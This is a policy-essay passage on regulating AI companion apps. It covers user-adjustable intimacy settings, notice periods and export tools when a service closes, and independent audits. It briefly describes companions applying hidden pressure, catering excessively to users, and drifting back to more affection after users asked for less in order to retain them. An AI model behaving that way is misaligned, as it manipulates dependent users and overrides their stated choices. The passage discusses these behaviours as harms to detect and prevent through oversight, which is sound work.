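A harsher measure isn't proportionate if a milder one would protect people equally well. Adjustable intimacy settings would interfere least, because users would decide how affectionate or persistent a companion should be. Some people on RedNote wanted adults to have a similar choice over a companion's role.

Such a setting could also help users keep to their own decisions. A request for less intimacy could take effect at once, and a request for more a day later. British online gambling rules similarly let customers lower a deposit limit immediately but make them wait at least 24 hours to raise it. The delay gives people time to reconsider without overruling them. However, the most dependent users may never turn the setting down, and a company that profits from attachment has little reason to encourage them to.

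In their article on precise regulation, 董 and 汪 propose focusing protection on the people who need it most. They would consider users' mental condition when deciding who is vulnerable, instead of relying on a single criterion. This would spare most adults unnecessary interference. But the provider would have to learn who is depressed or recently bereaved, and users might hide this if they thought they would lose their companion.

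Longer notice and better export tools would reduce the harm that closures cause, though not dependence itself. Yuan and colleagues suggest that companies also offer read-only access where possible and explain what a new app can't reproduce. Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who studies AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that platforms should give people ways to save memories, move their characters, and mourn. She thinks users can recover only when others acknowledge their distress, which society mostly fails to do. A minimum notice period of three months would be a small burden on companies compared with what users lose, though regulators would need an exception for actively dangerous services.

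Independent audits are the best of these options for harms that users can't see. An auditor could look for hidden pressure across thousands of conversations while users kept their companions. Audits would need an agreed measure of excessive catering. The auditor would also have to be independent of both the company and the government, or the worry about the state's own interests would still apply.

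Audits would also make intimacy settings more trustworthy. An auditor could open test accounts, ask each companion to be less affectionate, and check a month later whether the change had lasted. If a companion had become more affectionate again because affectionate characters keep more users, the company would have overridden its users' choice.
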